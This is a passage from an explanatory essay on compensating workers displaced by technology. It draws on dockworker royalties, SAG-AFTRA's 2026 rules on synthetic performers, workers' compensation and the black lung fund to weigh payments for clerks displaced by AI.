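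The longshoremen who remain have done very well. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported in *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* that in 2002 more than 400 clerks whose jobs would be lost to new technology were promised retraining, and every union dockworker was promised a job until retirement. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) gives average earnings of $243,000 in 2024 for full-time registered members. This figure comes from the employers and excludes casual workers.

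### The container royalty on the East Coast

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association won a royalty on each ton of cargo that moved in containers. Employers paid it from about 1960, and the payments grew as container use grew. In the mid-1960s New York employers also agreed to pay eligible longshoremen for 1,600 hours a year, and later 2,080, whether or not there was work for them.

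The container royalty began as compensation for lost jobs but became a bonus for people still working on the docks. Dockworkers who have worked enough hours receive it once a year, and in 2012 employers put the average at about $15,500. Most recipients started work long after containers arrived, while a man who left the docks in 1970 for lack of work gets nothing from it.

In October 2024 the same union closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Its members went back to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides argued about automation until January 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment. Employers may add semi-automated cranes if they also add a worker for each one, and all of the royalty now goes to the union's members. West Coast employers paid in 1960 to stop hiring people they did not need, whereas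 the East Coast rule may make employers hire such people. The rule works like a tax of one dockworker's pay on every new crane.

### The "Tilly tax" and the screen actors

In 2026 the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated with the film studios over synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy any particular actor. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Observers expected the union to ask for a payment nicknamed the "Tilly tax". A production that cast a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a union member would have earned for the role.

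Suppose a role pays $10,000 and a synthetic performer costs $2,000. A tax equal to the role's pay would raise the cost of the synthetic to $12,000, cancelling the saving on wages. Using it would then make sense only if it made the film worth at least $2,000 more than the human actor would. But the tax could be far larger than the actor's loss. An actor who could earn $7,000 from other work in the same weeks would lose $3,000, and a $3,000 charge would be enough to make the producer take that loss into account.

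The studios refused because they did not want to set a price for something they had not yet done, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. They agreed instead not to put a synthetic performer in a role that a union performer could play unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain with it. The union can take an unresolved case to arbitration, where the arbitrator may award more than the actor's fee.

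This rule works much like the tax, because saving money is not supposed to be reason enough. It is less predictable, since the contract does not define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks this uncertainty will deter producers, as will a process he expects to take about a month. The producer must also show that a digital replica of a real actor, who has to consent and be paid, would not be adequate. Members approved the four-year deal in June with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). It protects roles rather than specific people, so an actor who joins the union next year also benefits. TheWrap also mentions a Tilly tax for commercials.

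### What these workers had that office workers lack

| | Musicians, 1942 | West Coast docks, 1960 | Screen actors, 2026 | Insurance clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could they stop the work? | Yes, the companies needed them for new songs | Yes, ships would wait in port | Yes, as they did in 2023 | Rarely |
| Who would pay? | Six companies made most records | One employers' association | One employers' association | Thousands of separate firms |
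| What could the two sides count? | Records sold | Registered men and hours of work | Roles | Nothing that clearly matches a lost job |
| Who qualified? | Almost any working musician | Men fully registered in 1960 | Anyone working under the contract | Unclear, since some were never hired |

Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the share in banking and insurance is much lower. Even a well-organised office might strike too late, because clerks who walk out once software can do their work may only speed up its adoption. The longshoremen, by contrast, gave up their work rules for payment while ships still needed large gangs. Clerks also seldom have work rules that an employer would pay to remove.

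Limiting compensation to a closed list of workers makes the payments large enough to matter, because fewer people share the money. By Berliner's account, the musicians' fund paid about $2 million to 179,000 people in 1955, an average of $11.60 each. The dockers' fund could pay a man $7,920 because it excluded B men. Fast growth also helped. West Coast cargo nearly tripled in 17 years, so employers could wait for older men to retire. An insurer that sells about as many policies as before could not keep all its clerks busy while it waited for retirements.

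### Accidents at work

Many injured workers had no union either, but they won compensation through the law. In the nineteenth century, a worker who lost a hand in a machine usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. The employer could argue that the worker had been careless, that he had accepted the risk by taking the job, or that a fellow worker was to blame. Germany replaced this system in 1884, Britain began to do so in 1897, and most American states followed between 1911 and 1920.

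Under workers' compensation, the employer pays medical bills and a share of lost wages, often two-thirds, regardless of who was at fault. In return, the worker usually gives up the right to sue for more. This protected employers from large, unpredictable court awards, and many supported the system's introduction. Most employers buy insurance, and a larger firm's premium rises with its accidents, so injuries became a cost of production, like fuel. American unemployment insurance applies the same idea to lost jobs by raising a firm's contributions as its layoffs increase.

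Displacement resembles a workplace accident. An insurer that installs new software can expect some clerks to lose their jobs even though nobody has done anything wrong. The employer chooses the equipment, knows more about the risk than the clerks do, and can spread the cost over its customers more easily than one clerk can bear it. If the law can make an employer pay for a crushed hand without proof of fault, the fact that automating was legal is not enough reason for an employer to refuse to pay for a lost career.

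Nobody gains from a worker's crushed hand, but part of what a displaced clerk loses goes to customers as lower prices. Charging a factory for the whole injury therefore gives it the right incentive to fit a machine guard, while charging a firm for the clerk's whole loss would stop some worthwhile automation. Injuries are also easier to identify, because an accident has a date, a place and a victim on the payroll. It is harder to identify a graduate whom an insurer never hired because it had automated the work.

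Lung disease among coal miners is a closer parallel, because it develops slowly and a miner may have worked for several companies. American law makes a mine operator pay if officials can identify a responsible one. Otherwise a federal fund pays, financed by a tax on each ton of coal. A tax on AI tokens could likewise pay workers whose job loss nobody can trace to one firm. The coal tax has not covered the fund's costs, and the fund has borrowed billions of dollars from the Treasury. Miners' claims are also easier to verify than displaced clerks' claims would be, because a doctor can diagnose lung disease, while no examination could show whether an insurance clerk is out of work because of software, a recession or bad management.
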